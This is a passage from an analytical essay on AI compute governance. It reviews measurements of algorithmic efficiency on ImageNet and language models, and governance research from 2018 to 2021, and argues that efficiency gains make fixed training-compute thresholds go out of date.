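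All of these tasks had attracted heavy investment, and the field agreed that it had made great progress on them. Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates on similar tasks. They were less sure about others, such as some kinds of reasoning, where the same techniques might save little. They also thought growing spending on AI had probably helped keep efficiency rising. Private investment in AI start-ups grew from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. A halving time measured while investment was growing that fast might not last if investment levelled off.

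Dollar costs can fall much faster than the number of operations. Entrants in DAWNBench, a public contest, cut the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a 184-fold reduction. Better algorithms, cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips all contributed. A threshold set in FLOP would reflect only the gain from algorithms.

### How far the number could move

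The 44-fold figure was sensitive to small choices in the experiment. Hernandez and Brown point out that AlexNet reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 epochs and gained only 0.3 percentage points in the remaining 28. If its creators had stopped training at 62 epochs, the calculated saving would have been 30-fold.

Hernandez and Brown also changed the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much the network adjusts its parameters at each step. Researchers usually cut the rate tenfold at set points in training. With that schedule, many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st epoch, just after the first cut, which suggested that the schedule was delaying them. Hernandez and Brown instead lowered the rate smoothly for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four and made no meaningful difference to final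 accuracy.

The EfficientNet result also needed special treatment. Tan supplied it from a training run in which the warm-up, the opening phase when the learning rate gradually rises, lasted one epoch instead of five. The network needed only four epochs in total, so even one more would have reduced the saving noticeably, to 35-fold.

The doubling time is less sensitive to error than the total, because it depends on the logarithm of the saving. A 30-fold gain over the same seven years means a doubling every 17 months. If the total had been a half to a quarter of 44, the doubling time would have been between 19 and 24 months. At 24 months, the compute needed for a fixed capability would take 6.6 years to fall tenfold instead of 4.4. That difference would affect how often a threshold needs review, but either way the threshold would be badly out of date within a decade. Later researchers raised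 more basic criticisms of the method, including doubts about whether a single efficiency figure can apply to models of every size.

### Why the true figure might be higher

Hernandez and Brown nevertheless believed that 44-fold was too low, mainly because the measurement starts with AlexNet and so leaves out the progress that AlexNet itself represented. No earlier system had reached that accuracy, and scaling up the older methods to reach it might have taken an enormous amount of compute. They suggested, for example, that DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go equally well.

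This is plausible, but Hernandez and Brown did not measure it, and it matters for only some uses of a threshold. If regulators want to cover a capability that developers have already demonstrated, they need to know how fast the compute needed to reach it falls from then on, which the 44-fold figure estimates. If they want to cover a dangerous capability that no model has yet, they have to guess how much compute the first such model will take. A guess based on scaling up existing methods could be much too high if a new method gets there first. Hernandez and Brown did not apply this argument to regulation, but it implies that the first model with a new capability could be trained with less compute than the threshold.

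Their other reasons were more technical. Researchers tune networks for their final accuracy, and the target was the final accuracy of AlexNet alone. The newer networks would probably have reached it sooner if they had been tuned to do so. In the interview with Koehler and colleagues, Hernandez added that nobody had tried to optimise this measure. When researchers did aim for efficiency, they usually tried to reduce the compute needed to run a network rather than to train it. The version of AlexNet in the experiment also started from better initial parameter values than the original, which made the baseline harder to beat.

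Hernandez and Brown also left out gains from less precise arithmetic and fuller use of chips. These make a training run cheaper or quicker but do not reduce the number of operations, so leaving them out was correct for judging a threshold set in FLOP.

Researchers mostly found the 44-fold figure surprisingly high. The gain had been 25-fold up to 2018, and Hernandez told Koehler that AI researchers tended to expect about tenfold. By current estimates, though, this rate of progress was slow. Doubling every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more.

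### Multiplying the two trends

Both trends were measured in operations, so Hernandez and Brown could multiply them to get their figure of 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. They used ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold efficiency gain because the compute trend ended in 2018 and EfficientNet did not appear until 2019.

The product was hard to interpret. The researchers first considered what an elite team in 2012 could have done with an enormous amount of compute, but nobody can observe that. Clever physicists who knew nothing of modern machine learning could have stood in for the team, but this would have been very expensive. The researchers settled on scaling up the models of 2012 without adding any new ideas.

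The estimate applies a 25-fold gain, measured on training runs on the scale of AlexNet, to runs 300,000 times larger. It therefore assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at both scales. Hernandez and Brown had no measurements of any one method across that range. They argued that 25 was more likely to be too low than too high, because efficiency had improved faster in translation and games than in image recognition, and the training runs in those two fields were closer in scale to the largest of the time.

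Most of the 7.5-million-fold increase comes from spending. By the 2018 analysis, Moore's law accounts for about a sevenfold gain over the period, which leaves roughly 43,000-fold from developers using more chips and running them for longer. Better algorithms contributed 25-fold, more than Moore's law but far less than the extra chips and running time. When Koehler and colleagues interviewed Hernandez, Koehler asked how effects of 25-fold and 300,000-fold could be close in size. Hernandez replied that 25 was a lower bound, and that the true figure could sometimes be 100 or 1,000 times higher because the measurement missed new capabilities.

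Hernandez also made an argument that doesn't depend on those guesses. Efficiency and the number of operations used multiply together, so doubling either one doubles effective compute. A forecaster could have treated a twofold efficiency gain over about five years as minor, but a 25-fold gain would make a forecast based on compute alone seriously wrong.

### What they told policymakers

An addendum to the 2018 analysis recommended that governments consider giving more money to academic AI research, because some of it was becoming too expensive for universities. Amodei and Hernandez also wrote that rapid growth in capabilities was likely enough that it was critical to start work on safety and malicious use at once, but they did not propose any limit on compute.

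The advice in 2020 was mainly to measure more. In a post announcing the result, OpenAI suggested that tracking efficiency could give policymakers a better idea of what AI capabilities would cost to deploy and how that cost would change. Hernandez and Brown declined to forecast whether the trend would continue, but they said that gains of only about twofold every five years would count as a slowdown. OpenAI promised to keep tracking the records and invited other researchers to submit theirs. But it last changed the list of records on 1 June 2020, within weeks of publishing the paper, and the paper had already covered every network on the list.

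Neither the paper nor the post mentions regulating AI by the compute used to train it, and neither discusses thresholds, licences or export controls. Hernandez's interview with Koehler and colleagues came closest to the subject when Koehler asked whether people should work with governments that might regulate AI hardware. Hernandez answered that hardware experts could be very useful in policy and forecasting, but did not say that better algorithms might undermine such rules. Hernandez also brought up coordinating to slow AI down, and said this would be amazing to have but seemed too far away to be worth much personal thought.

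The objection to fixed thresholds is an inference from the 2020 measurement. The inference is a short one, because OpenAI's post compares compute in different years to dollars that need adjusting for inflation. Legal scholars later used the same comparison when they discussed thresholds set in effective compute. The adjustment runs in the opposite direction, since a dollar buys less each year and an operation achieves more. At the ImageNet rate, a threshold would have had to fall to a forty-fourth of its original level in seven years to keep covering the same capability.

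## Disputes about the rate of progress, 2020 to 2022

Forecasters were among the first to use the 16-month figure. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It estimated when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra first guessed how much compute this would take with the methods of 2020, mostly by comparison with the human brain and its evolution, then estimated when cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms would make the training affordable. To estimate how quickly better algorithms would halve the compute needed, Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown.

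### A slower guess for a broader task

Cotra thought a halving time of 16 months was too short. According to Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra instead assumed a halving every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the biological comparison. Researchers can try an idea on ImageNet, look at the score and adjust, but they can't do this with a transformative model because none exists, so any savings would have to come from work on other tasks. Such a model might also need vision, language and motor control together, and reducing the compute needed to learn one of them would not halve the total. Cotra admitted to having done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and expected many readers to choose a different adjustment.

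Hernandez and Brown had thought their measurement understated the gain because it left out breakthroughs. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Cotra applied the slower rate to steady improvement and treated breakthroughs separately.

Cotra also capped the total saving, at a level that varied with the biological comparison, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. A cap would matter for compute governance because a threshold can keep working indefinitely if the compute needed for a dangerous capability stops falling while it is still large enough for governments to monitor.

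Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament in which just over thirty experienced forecasters estimated how far training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by 2024 and 2030. Their median answers imply a halving time of 1.6 years, or 19 months. Some argued that leading researchers cared more about accuracy than efficiency. Others pointed out that the source for the measurements was rarely updated, which was true of OpenAI's list.

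*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, identifies algorithmic progress as the input that contributed most to the error in Cotra's forecast. Cotra's assumption was equivalent to about 30 percent a year, compared with 200 percent in later estimates. The essay attributes the low figure to the easy task used in the 2020 measurement. That can't be the whole explanation, because the measurement found a doubling every 16 months, or 68 percent a year, and Cotra then cut that rate by about half.

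### Uneven progress across computing

Cotra was cautious because she doubted whether progress on one task was a good guide to progress on another. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied this question for conventional algorithms, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. If the number of steps grows with the square of the size, for example, doubling the length of a list quadruples the steps.

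Nearly half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, because someone had replaced an algorithm whose cost grew exponentially with one whose cost grew far more slowly. The gains also depended on the size of the problem:

| Size of problem | Median improvement a year | Equivalent halving time | Families that improved faster than hardware |
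|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 12 years | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 5 years | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 2.8 years | 43% |

Hardware improved smoothly over the period, while algorithms improved in large and infrequent jumps. Sherry and Thompson estimated a 0.5 percent chance per year that a quadratic-time algorithm would be replaced by a linear-time one.

These figures don't measure the rate of progress in AI. Sherry and Thompson studied only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which neural networks never do. In a 2022 summary of their work, they listed the ImageNet study among those "not strictly comparable to algorithms". They suggested that algorithms matter especially in machine learning because its datasets are so large, but they didn't measure this. Their results are more useful as a reason for caution about the 16-month figure, which came from one task and small training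 runs. In conventional computing, the measured rate of progress can vary enormously with the task and the size of the problem.

### A gain without a new architecture

Language models had a jump of this kind in March 2022. Their training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best division by training over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that N and D should grow in equal proportion. Developers had been making their models much larger while the amount of text stayed about the same.

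The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Two of the best-known models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and Gopher, from Google-owned DeepMind, had only one or two tokens per parameter. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and *EfficientLLM* (2025) puts its training text at about 300 billion tokens. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues used as much compute as Gopher had taken to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points higher.

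Chinchilla improved performance at fixed compute, without a new architecture or better chips. The experiment therefore doesn't give a halving time directly, but any developer who read the paper could use its finding to match an older model with less compute in their next training run. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. If the rule holds, that model would be better than GPT-3, so matching GPT-3 would take less than 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

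The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter minimises only training compute. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more text than this ratio implies, despite the higher training cost. A commercial model may therefore use well over the minimum compute needed for its capability. This makes a compute threshold somewhat more durable than the falling minimum suggests, at least for developers who expect many users.

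### One formula for 124 networks

Hernandez and Brown had suggested a way to improve on their method. Researchers could use scaling laws to estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to reach newer levels of performance, instead of comparing networks at one score. Erdil and Besiroglu took this approach in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, a December 2022 paper for the research group Epoch AI.

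Erdil and Besiroglu gathered published ImageNet results for 124 vision models instead of training their own. They recorded each model's year, training compute and number of training images, and fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from all three. They used at most three models from any one paper. They excluded re-implementations of older models, whose results they found unreliable, and models designed by automated search, which probably respond differently to scale. Hernandez and Brown had relied mainly on re-implementations, and their most efficient model, EfficientNet, came from an automated search. The two studies can therefore have very little data in common, although both use ImageNet.

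Without its term for random noise, the formula is:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(images)

P is top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the model's first guess is correct. C and D are effective compute and effective data, on a logarithmic scale. Compute and images are measured in multiples of what AlexNet used. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, plentiful compute can't make up for a severe shortage of data, or the reverse.

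The halving time comes from comparing two coefficients. Better methods add 0.159 to C each year, while doubling the compute adds 0.154 × log 2, or 0.107. A year of research is therefore worth about one and a half doublings of compute, or one doubling every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data, which gave an average of 8.95 months and a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. They also describe the gain as 101 percent a year. This rate is continuously compounded, so it means growth of about 2.7-fold a year rather than a simple doubling, which would give a halving time of twelve months.

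Erdil and Besiroglu's headline result was a doubling time of nine months, but their interval runs from a 39 percent gain each year to a tenfold gain. As they acknowledge in their summary of the paper, the interval includes the earlier figure of 16 months, so they had not shown that figure to be wrong. Quite different coefficients also matched the data almost equally well, and the researchers had to assume in advance that most coefficients were small to avoid unrealistic results. They also assumed a constant rate of progress, because they had too few models from the early years to tell whether it had changed.

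### Saving compute and saving data

Some innovations let a developer reach the same accuracy with less compute, and others with fewer training images. The formula has a separate year term for data, so Erdil and Besiroglu could estimate the two effects separately. They estimated that better methods had increased the effective amount of data by 38 percent a year, but the interval ran from −47 to 134 percent, so the true effect could be zero.

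They also estimated how much each cause contributed to the improvement from one well-known model to another. Each cause's share depends on the order in which the year, compute and data are changed, so they averaged over every possible order, using Shapley values from game theory. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, compute-saving methods accounted for 60 percent of the gain, extra compute for 35 percent, and data-saving methods for 5 percent. Across all pairs, compute-saving methods accounted for at least three-quarters of the progress from algorithms. Algorithms and extra compute each contributed roughly 45 percent of the total improvement, and extra data about 10 percent. Algorithms contributed more in the early years and compute more in the later ones.

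This split supports the objection to thresholds, because compute-saving methods reduce the quantity on which thresholds are based. A method that needs fewer photographs may help a developer who has few of them, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of operations. The evidence on data is weak, though. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of the researchers explained that more than half of the models had used the same training set, which left the formula "highly uncertain about the dataset side of things".

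### Whether the chosen accuracy matters

Erdil and Besiroglu's main criticism of the 2020 method was that the answer depends on the benchmark and the score one picks. If the score is easy, older methods can reach it with a modest amount of extra compute, and newer methods seem to save little. If the score is hard, older methods might need an almost unlimited amount, and the saving looks immense. They illustrated this by using their formula to predict the halving time at five levels of accuracy:

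| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

They concluded that the choice of accuracy level can change the result about tenfold. Nearly all of that difference comes from the last row and is largely due to the formula. The fitted coefficients limit accuracy to about 86 percent for a model with 2012 methods and as many images as AlexNet had, however much compute one adds. The predicted compute rises without bound as accuracy approaches that limit, so a halving time of three weeks is a poor measure of the pace of research. The halving time changes by only a month between 60 and 80 percent accuracy.

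Hernandez and Brown's evidence comes from this flatter range. They reported that training compute halved every 16 months at AlexNet's level of accuracy and every 17 months at ResNet-50's, which is about 76 percent top-1, though OpenAI's own list implies a faster rate for ResNet-50. They also made a rougher comparison of the compute needed to run a finished network, which halved every 15 months at the lower level and every 13 at the higher one. The two studies therefore agree that the choice of accuracy level makes little difference within the moderate range.

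The choice of accuracy level also can't explain why one study found 16 months and the other nine. Erdil and Besiroglu give it as one of two reasons, citing a top-1 accuracy of 36.7 percent for AlexNet. That looks like its error rate, since their appendix puts the accuracy at about 63 percent. At 60 percent, their formula gives 7.7 months, still less than half of Hernandez and Brown's figure. Their other reason is that re-implemented models all benefit from modern software libraries, which hides some of the progress. But such libraries mostly speed up the chips, which doesn't affect a threshold set in FLOP. The remaining explanations are chance and the different sets of models, and the interval is wide enough that chance alone could explain the difference.

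The criticism is stronger for the capabilities that worry regulators most, which only the newest models have. Older methods may be unable to produce these capabilities with any amount of compute, and a measurement on an easier task could badly understate how fast the compute needed for them will fall.

### How long a 2020 threshold would have lasted

Suppose a government had passed a law in May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, to cover every model with GPT-3's capabilities. Suppose also that it had set the threshold at GPT-3's own training compute of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The table shows how much compute the same capabilities would have needed 31 months later, when Erdil and Besiroglu published their paper. It uses the two ImageNet estimates, both ends of the 2022 interval, and 30 months as a middle value for Cotra's assumption.

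| Halving time | Basis | Compute needed in December 2022 | Time to a tenfold fall | Date of the tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55 months | Low end of the 2022 interval | 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 12 months | May 2021 |
| 9 months | Erdil and Besiroglu | 3 × 10²² FLOP | 30 months | November 2022 |
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown | 8 × 10²² FLOP | 53 months | October 2024 |
| 25.4 months | High end of the 2022 interval | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 84 months | May 2027 |
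| 30 months | Cotra | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 100 months | September 2028 |

A threshold set exactly at GPT-3's compute would have started to fail at once, because any efficiency gain would let developers train an equally capable model with less compute than the threshold. A careful drafter would leave a margin. A threshold ten times lower, at 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, would have covered such models until the date in the last column. If the compute required halved every nine months, that margin ran out just before the paper came out, whereas if it halved every 30 months, the margin would last until 2028.

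The government could instead have written a falling threshold into the law. If it had assumed a halving time of 16 months, the threshold would have been 8 × 10²² FLOP in December 2022. If the true halving time was nine months, a developer could have matched GPT-3 with a little over a third of that compute and avoided regulation. If it was 30 months, the threshold would have been about half the compute needed to match GPT-3, and the law would have covered weaker models that nobody meant to regulate. Either error is small compared with the uncertainty in the 2022 study, whose interval gives a 180-fold range for the compute needed by that December.

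### From photographs to text

The example applies rates from image classification to a language model, which is questionable for several reasons. Researchers had worked on ImageNet for a decade and had become good at it in particular. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the study's researchers called some of this progress "overlearning". The evidence was an experiment in which a form of training lowered a model's ImageNet score but made it better at classifying other kinds of images after further training. The researcher also thought that quick feedback on ImageNet had sped up progress, much as Cotra had argued, and advised against using a rate of about one doubling a year to forecast general AI.

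Hernandez and Brown, however, found faster progress in translation, with halving times of four to six months. If language models had kept up that pace, the nine-month row would understate their efficiency gains.

Scale is a further difficulty because a method's advantage can depend on the size of the run, and GPT-3 took about 660,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt a small network from 1989. Modern training techniques cut its error by more than half with no extra compute or data, but a miniature Transformer with the same compute did badly.

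Vision models were also trained on a fixed set of photographs, while developers of language models could keep adding text, and Chinchilla showed how much performance they had lost by not doing so. It is harder to choose which measure of performance to hold constant for language models. ImageNet has a single score, but GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write prose, and the compute needed for each ability might fall at a different rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) avoided that problem by measuring how well models predict text, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

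The rates for both vision and language come from years in which researchers had more compute each year to experiment with, which leaves some doubt about whether they would hold under a compute limit. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about what would happen if governments stopped the largest training runs. One argued that better algorithms come from huge numbers of experiments, so progress would stall once compute stopped growing. Another replied that most of those experiments are small and would continue under a limit on large runs. If the second commenter is right, a limit on training compute would barely change the halving time, and the limit would go out of date nearly as fast as the table suggests.

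## What governance researchers said about efficiency, 2018 to 2021

Dafoe (2018) called scholarly attention to the governance of advanced AI "negligible" in *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at Oxford University. No government had yet set a compute threshold for training, so nobody had to explain how one would remain useful as algorithms improved. But some researchers had begun to argue that governments could steer AI through its hardware, and others were asking how AI's need for data and compute might change.

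Seven texts from 2018 to 2021 give an idea of how far researchers connected efficiency gains with compute governance. The relevant questions are whether each text mentions efficiency gains, whether it treats them as a problem for controlling compute, whether it says a numerical threshold would go out of date, and whether it offers a remedy.

### The case for hardware, and a doubt about it

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) made an early case for governing AI through chips, using arguments that Sastry and colleagues later developed. Hwang expected states to struggle to control research, software or specialists for long, whereas advanced chips come from a few companies with large, fixed factories. Hwang had in mind export controls, trade policy, support for domestic chip makers and standards for chip design, rather than a limit on the compute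 used in a training run.

Hwang then warned that this advantage "may not be permanent". Researchers were working on one-shot learning, in which a model learns from very few examples, and on transfer learning, in which it applies what it learned in one field to another. Both might reduce the need for computing power. Hwang added that worries about access to hardware could attract investment to such methods, but gave no evidence on the size of the effect. If Hwang is right, a government that restricts chips encourages the progress that weakens the restriction, and a halving time measured before the restriction would be too long for the period after it. A commenter on Erdil and Besiroglu's paper predicted the opposite, that progress in algorithms would stall without growing compute.

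Needing fewer examples also reduces compute less reliably than Hwang's warning suggests. If a model needs half as many examples and nothing else changes, training takes half as many operations. But developers can also reduce the data they need by using more compute, as Hwang describes earlier in the same paper. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi without records of human games, by playing huge numbers of games against itself. Developers can train a robot arm in simulation instead of collecting real-world data, but this uses more computation. Two years after Hwang's paper, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a handful of examples, but only after an enormous training run.

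Hwang allowed that the new methods might matter only in some fields and that large amounts of compute would probably remain essential. Hwang's general advice was that any policy on such a fast-moving technology has to allow for the possibility that its assumptions will change, but Hwang didn't say how a rule could do that. Even so, Hwang's paper comes closer to the efficiency objection than any other text of these years, and Hwang wrote it two years before Hernandez and Brown published their measurement.

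### Two effects of greater efficiency

The most careful analysis of efficiency in this period was about data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) examined what would happen if AI systems could reach the same performance with fewer training examples. Using a simple model, they found only partial support for the common expectation that companies with little data would then catch up with the large technology firms.

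In the model, f(d) is the performance of a system trained on an amount of data d. More data always improves performance, but beyond some point each further example adds less than the one before. A more efficient method changes the curve to

f(g(d)), where g(d) > d

A developer with d examples now gets the performance that used to require g(d) examples. Developers need less data to reach any given level of performance, so more of them can reach it. Tucker and colleagues call this the access effect, and on a graph it moves the curve to the left. Each developer also gets better performance from the data it already has, which is called the performance effect and moves the curve up.

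They describe two simple forms that g could take. Better sensors, or a more careful choice of examples, might make each example worth several old ones, so that g(d) = a × d, with a greater than 1. Transfer learning or simulated data might instead give every developer the same extra amount, so that g(d) = d + c. The difference matters a great deal for competition. Suppose, for illustration, that performance rises by ten points each time the data increases tenfold:

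| Method | Small developer, 1,000 examples | Large developer, 1 million examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 30 points | 60 points | 30 points |
| Each example is worth ten old ones | 40 points | 70 points | 30 points |
| Everyone gains the equivalent of 1 million examples | 60 points | 63 points | 3 points |

If each example becomes as useful as ten were before, the small developer could reach its old score of 30 with only 100 examples, but it is still as far behind the large developer as it was. It almost catches up if everyone instead gains the same million examples.

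Effective compute works like the multiplying case, with efficiency gains multiplying compute by a factor a. Replacing data with compute in the model gives both halves of the efficiency objection. The access effect means that a capability that once needed more compute than the threshold T comes to need less. The performance effect means that the best model a developer can train without reaching T improves from f(T) to f(a × T). At the ImageNet rate, a would be 44 after seven years.

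Tucker and colleagues did not take this step. They wrote that they "omit considerations of computational cost from our analysis", and their paper proposes no controls on compute and no legal thresholds. They did suggest that others study what would happen if the gains from extra compute, or access to the best algorithms, changed. In 2023, researchers applied the two effects to compute.

### Why cheaper capability need not help the followers

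If every developer can use the new method, the order of the competitors doesn't change, and the one with the most data still has the best system. This is enough to protect the leader in a market where most customers choose the best product. The table's middle row is an example.

Tucker and colleagues gave further reasons why large firms might even pull ahead. A better recommendation system that raises users' activity by 5 percent earns more for a company with many users than for one with few. Some products, such as self-driving cars, are worthless until they reach a certain standard, and an efficiency gain may allow only the leading firms to reach it. Small improvements near the top of a scale can also be valuable. A system that gets 99 percent of tasks right completes an average of 99 tasks before its first error, while one that gets 99.9 percent right completes 999.

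They presented these as possibilities and accepted that the levelling effects might be stronger. On tasks with a natural ceiling, such as recognising faces, everyone eventually comes close to perfect and the differences shrink. Hwang had also expected the largest firms to benefit, but for a different reason. Self-play and simulation replace data with compute, and companies such as Google and Facebook already had plenty of it.

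Only some of this carries over from markets to regulation. A company's number of users affects its revenue but not whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The point about standards is more useful. Suppose a dangerous capability requires 65 points in the table. With the old method, nobody has it. When each example becomes worth ten, the large developer passes 65 and the small one is still at 40. A regulator who watches only the largest developers would see the danger when it first appeared, and would have some time before others could reproduce it. This is the reasoning behind a threshold tied to the frontier.

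It is less clear whether better algorithms would make the leaders want more compute or less. Tucker and colleagues raised the equivalent question about data. If each example becomes worth a old ones, the benefit of one more example is

a × f′(a × d)

where f′ is the slope of the original curve. The factor a increases the benefit, but the slope is lower at a × d than at d because of diminishing returns. They concluded that extra data becomes more valuable in this case. That is true only if returns diminish slowly enough. On the curve used for the table, the two changes cancel exactly, and the benefit stays the same. If compute behaves in a similar way, an efficiency gain alone doesn't tell a regulator whether the largest training runs will grow or shrink.

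### Misuse depends on defence

The access effect also applies to people who intend harm. Tucker and colleagues point out that fake videos of real people would cause much less trouble if making one required thousands of hours of footage. A system of the time needed as few as 32 frames.

But defenders also gain access, and their tools improve too. Software that finds security flaws automatically can help an attacker break into a system or help its developer fix the flaws before release. Tucker and colleagues therefore thought the overall effect on misuse would depend on whether attack or defence has the advantage in a given field, how quickly people adopt the defences, and whose abilities improve faster as efficiency rises. They did not estimate any of these, and they expected the answer to vary by field.

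A regulator setting a compute threshold can therefore use the halving time to estimate how fast a capability will spread, but not how dangerous it will be once it has. Lowering the threshold at the same pace keeps the capability covered, but if good defences are in place by then, the rule may burden many small developers for little benefit. Heim and Koessler later made a similar argument. If attackers gain more than defenders, however, the case for lowering the threshold at that pace is strong.

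### Sudden breakthroughs

Tucker and colleagues treated efficiency as a shift from one curve to another and said nothing about how quickly it would happen. Dafoe's research agenda, written two years earlier, had considered that question. Dafoe thought that AI might progress in jumps because it needs several inputs at once and the scarcest one holds back the rest. A footnote gives a simple version:

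progress = min(X, Y, Z)

If compute and data are at 1 but algorithms are at 0, progress is 0, and a discovery that raises algorithms to 1 immediately raises progress to 1. Dafoe called the unused compute in such a case a "hardware overhang", a large stock of chips that developers could put to new use after an algorithmic breakthrough. A fairly simple change to an algorithm had recently brought very large improvements at Atari games, and Dafoe found it plausible that many similar changes remained to be found.

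An overhang would be worse for a fixed threshold than the steady decline in required compute that the usual formula assumes. The compute needed for a capability might stay above the threshold for years and then fall far below it in one step, when many developers already owned enough chips. Lowering the threshold by a set percentage each year would not help much. Real progress has been uneven, as the ImageNet records show, but less so than in this scenario.

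Dafoe did not apply the idea to rules on compute. In a separate section of the agenda, on international security, he asked how a government or company might close off research or "assets (like compute)" and what the advantages and drawbacks would be. He did not mention there that better algorithms could reduce the value of those assets. He also thought that countries would be more willing to agree on limits if a country that cheated needed a long time to gain a dangerous lead. Better algorithms could shorten that time, but this too is an inference.

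The agenda proposes research to measure the compute, talent, data and money going into AI, and to model how they combine to produce progress. Dafoe called this model the AI production function. Researchers would use it to make predictions and correct it when its predictions were wrong. Dafoe suggested the model for forecasting, but a regulator would need something like it to know how fast a compute threshold was becoming outdated.

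### Proposals to oversee compute

By 2021 the idea of governing compute had become more specific. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) collected project ideas for junior researchers, contributed by people at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Dafoe and Tucker had also worked. Anderljung wrote the section on compute, which he called a very promising way to govern AI, for reasons much like Hwang's.

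Anderljung described an unpublished proposal by Shahar Avin for "sliding scale regulation", in which organisations with access to more compute would face more rules and checks. Those with a great deal would have to report what they used it for, false reports would be illegal, and a regulator would carry out spot checks. Anderljung also mentioned that cloud companies might cap the amount any one customer could use. These ideas are the closest thing to a compute threshold in the seven texts, but none includes a number. Unlike a training threshold, which counts the operations used to train one model, they are based on the compute an organisation can use.

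Better algorithms would also weaken a sliding scale, because an organisation that kept the same chips would stay at the same point on the scale while its models improved. But a moderate efficiency gain would do less damage to a sliding scale than to a single threshold, because the scale has no single line below which a developer escapes every duty.

Anderljung's section lists conditions under which good compute governance would probably not be enough, but it does not discuss algorithms in this way. One condition is that "small amounts of compute can accomplish a lot of harm", and another is that people can spread their computing across many places without leaving a trace. The strong version of the efficiency objection predicts the first condition, but Anderljung did not say what might cause it. This is a little surprising, because the year before, Anderljung had co-written the paper that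 described the access effect. However, the list was only a set of research suggestions, and Anderljung and Carlier explained that each idea represented its writer's views.

A more modest proposal was to measure compute accurately. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could prove their claims about their work, Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues (2020) found no standard method for measuring the compute used in a project. They recommended that at least one AI company account for a single project in great detail, to find out whether others could do the same. An outside auditor could then compare the compute a company owned with the compute it had reported, and ask how the rest was being used. They opposed making such detailed reports compulsory for everyone, because the work is costly and the benefits were uncertain.

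Brundage and colleagues identified a difficulty that had also arisen with the MTOPS formula in the old export limits. A plain count of operations can mislead because chips can perform them at different levels of precision, and an 8-bit operation needs much less hardware than a 64-bit one. Enforcing a compute threshold requires a reliable count, as does measuring how fast the compute needed for a capability falls, but they did not recommend counting operations for either purpose. Their chapter on hardware does not discuss efficiency gains. In it, they assume that more computing power makes AI more powerful, "all things being equal", and note in a footnote that experts disagree about how much large amounts of compute matter.

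### Measuring AI from inside government

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should measure AI development themselves. They said that technology was moving faster than policy, and that officials who learned about AI by occasionally convening experts would keep being surprised. They argued that governments could monitor AI continuously, as they already do with inflation and traffic.

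Whittlestone and Clark suggested that officials could read research papers to work out how much computation it took to achieve a given capability. Officials could also watch where developers were using large amounts of compute, which might give early notice of who was about to build a highly capable system. For language models in particular, Whittlestone and Clark saw a direct relationship between compute and the potential for benefit or harm.

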